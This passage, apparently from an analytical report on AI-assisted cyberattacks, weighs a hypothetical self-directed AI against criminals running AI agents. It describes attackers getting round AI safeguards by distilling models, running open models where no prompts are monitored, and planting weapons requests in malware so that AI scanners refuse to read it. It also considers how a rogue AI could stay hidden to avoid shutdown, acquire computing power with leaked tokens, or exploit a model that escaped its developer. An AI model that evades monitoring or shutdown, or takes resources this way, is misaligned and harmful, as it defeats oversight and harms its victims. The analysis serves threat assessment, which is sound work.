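Even exploit_agent isn't self-directed, because someone decided to attack websites and set it up for that purpose. Riley reports that its settings include a Russian comment about where the user should enter the keys for the AI services ("right here, not in the chat"), so a person was expected to supply the accounts. The operator had a person's money and identity but barely supervised the system. A self-directed AI would have very little advantage over this combination, which criminals were already using in 2026.

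Many attackers don't have to build such a system themselves. Google saw intruders use CAIRN, an open-source set of AI agents meant for penetration testing, in an attack on the American aerospace sector. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using similar testing software for highly automated intrusions.

### Speed at the cost of stealth

Google found that these systems give up stealth for speed. An agent that runs without restrictions leaves many traces, which for now makes it easier to detect. Similarly, in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking networks than at avoiding notice.

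Noise only hurts attackers if defenders react in time. In August attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, before its maker had fixed them. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written by language models. Riley writes that in one of them, the attackers took control of the domain within minutes of getting in. Even the security team that cut off CISA's testers within 20 minutes might have been too slow to stop them.

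How much an attacker minds being noticed depends on its goal. Ransomware gangs and access brokers want many victims quickly, and Google thinks a small loss of precision hurts them very little. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years can't accept the same loss. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-funded state groups still have an edge in long, targeted operations.

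A self-directed AI could be in either position. If it only needed a few footholds somewhere, it could accept losing most of them. If it had to stay hidden to avoid being shut down, every noisy attack would put the whole project at risk, and it would have to be good at avoiding detection, which is what current agents do worst. A fast attack isn't always noisy, though. In the six-hour theft, the agents sent their traffic through the first victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

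### Fifty attempts

An AI can make up for a low success rate by trying often. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

At the pace of the DeepSeek trial, one person could supervise about eight agents, and with eight attempts the chance is only 34%. On these assumptions, an AI that needs no supervision has a large advantage over a person who supervises their agents, but none over a person who starts 50 agents and leaves them alone.

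Fifty copies of one model are likely to find fewer flaws than 50 independent attackers of similar skill. The copies learned from the same data, so they tend to notice the same clues, try the same methods and overlook the same flaws. If they behaved identically, 50 would do no better than one. Suppose instead that their results vary, and that one company in ten has a flaw each copy finds half the time, while the other nine have none that the model can find. One copy has a 5% chance of finding a flaw at a company picked at random. Fifty copies have only about a 10% chance, because all 50 fail at nine companies in ten.

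The trial with DeepSeek provides some evidence of this. Of the 13 people with AI who found flaws on internal machines, 12 got in through GoFinance. Two people without AI broke in through a network gateway instead. Only one person with AI had the agent try the gateway, and the attempt failed. The people without AI also found 16 flaws that nobody in the AI group found, 11 of them rated high or critical, although the AI group found far more flaws overall. The shared network explains part of the overlap, since GoFinance may have been the easiest way in. But people with different habits evidently found some flaws that copies of one model missed.

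An attacker can vary the attempts by using several models, as the operator of exploit_agent did, or by telling each copy to examine a different part of the target. Random variation in a model's output also helps, but not if the model doesn't understand the flaw, because even hundreds of attempts may fail when each has almost no chance of success. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

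The lack of independence matters less to an attacker that will accept any target. If 50 copies each attack a different company with a 5% chance of success, they will break into 2.5 companies on average whether or not their attempts are independent. Similar copies make the results more uneven. Usually they all fail, but many succeed at once when a flaw they understand appears in widely used software.

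### Has someone already found every flaw?

Some sceptics think that even a very capable AI would find little left to exploit, because thousands of criminals with time and good tools are already competing for vulnerable machines. They argue that teams with specialised software would long ago have found any flaw that a general-purpose AI could discover, so any machine worth attacking would already be infected or patched. They apply the same reasoning to poorly guarded cryptocurrency, arguing that other thieves would already have taken any large sums.

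People who work in security reply that finding a flaw doesn't mean it gets fixed. Some companies legally build exploits and sell them to governments, which want the flaws to stay open. Someone may know about a flaw for years without telling the software's maker, and can use it against anyone who has the software during that time. Others reply that special-purpose tools don't always win, because general-purpose language models have often beaten programs built for a single language task.

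In 2026, Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found zero-days in all the major browsers and operating systems, which specialists had searched for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that few flaws were left. The best evidence for that idea is curl, where the model found almost nothing. A small program that many people examine may run out of flaws that current models can find.

The reply about hoarded exploits is also fairly strong. Attackers use dozens of zero-days a year, so they clearly know of many flaws that the software makers don't. But a hoard only helps whoever has it, and a self-directed AI would start without one, while some governments have been buying exploits for years. If the AI found a flaw that a government already knew about, it could attack the same targets but would have no edge over that government. If defenders used AI to find the flaw and fixed it, neither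 could use it.

An attacker who arrives late can still find something to take, though the sceptics also assume otherwise. Many attackers can use the same flaw, as at least ten groups did with the SAP NetWeaver zero-day. A newcomer can also throw out a previous intruder. One script on the exploit_agent server removed rival attackers' webshells, although this supports the sceptics' point that criminals compete for the same machines. In RAND's tests, one model's task was easier because another model had been there first.

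Most attackers don't need undiscovered flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that they are "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. These flaws remain exploitable until the target installs the patch, even if other attackers have already found them.

The argument is a better reason to doubt that a self-directed AI would have an edge over people with the same AI. If thousands of people use similar models to turn each patch into an exploit, one more attacker will seldom be the first to exploit a flaw. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of the flaws' publication. An AI that did the same would have been one of many, and to stand out it would need a better model than its rivals have.

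### Who has the strongest models

Criminals who use AI often can't use the same models as their opponents, because the public versions of the strongest models have safeguards against helping with attacks. They can pick a model that refuses less often, but it will usually be weaker. A self-directed AI that wasn't trained to refuse wouldn't have this limitation.

Hackers who use AI tools have several ways to reduce their dependence on AI companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a Chinese espionage group used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex while building an automated attack system. Other groups try to copy a strong model by sending it huge numbers of prompts and training their own model on the answers. Google estimates that some of these campaigns against its models exceeded 100 million prompts. Another group linked to China is suspected of running freely downloadable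 models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. In April, an attacker used a leaked access token to set up powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense. A self-directed AI could obtain computing power in the same way, without passing an identity check.

The AI would have its largest edge if it were a model that no other attacker had, such as one that an AI company lost control of before release. Other attackers would have only the previous generation, and one generation can make a big difference, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. The lead would probably last months rather than years, given how quickly rival models have caught up. During that time, the AI's most dangerous opponent would be the company that built it, which would have the same model, far more computing power and a strong reason to look for it.

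Defenders with access to strong models can also reduce an attacker's edge. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes two AI agents that the company uses, Big Sleep to look for unknown flaws and CodeMender to repair them. Defenders also know which machines they own and can watch all of them at once, and autonomous attackers make noise that monitoring systems can detect. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests without defenders leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They recommend testing attackers against defenders who can notice and stop them, though this is much more expensive and the result depends on how good the defenders are.

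Access also varies among defenders. A company in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview months before most attackers had anything comparable, while a small business may depend on its software suppliers. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. SiliconANGLE reports that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code.
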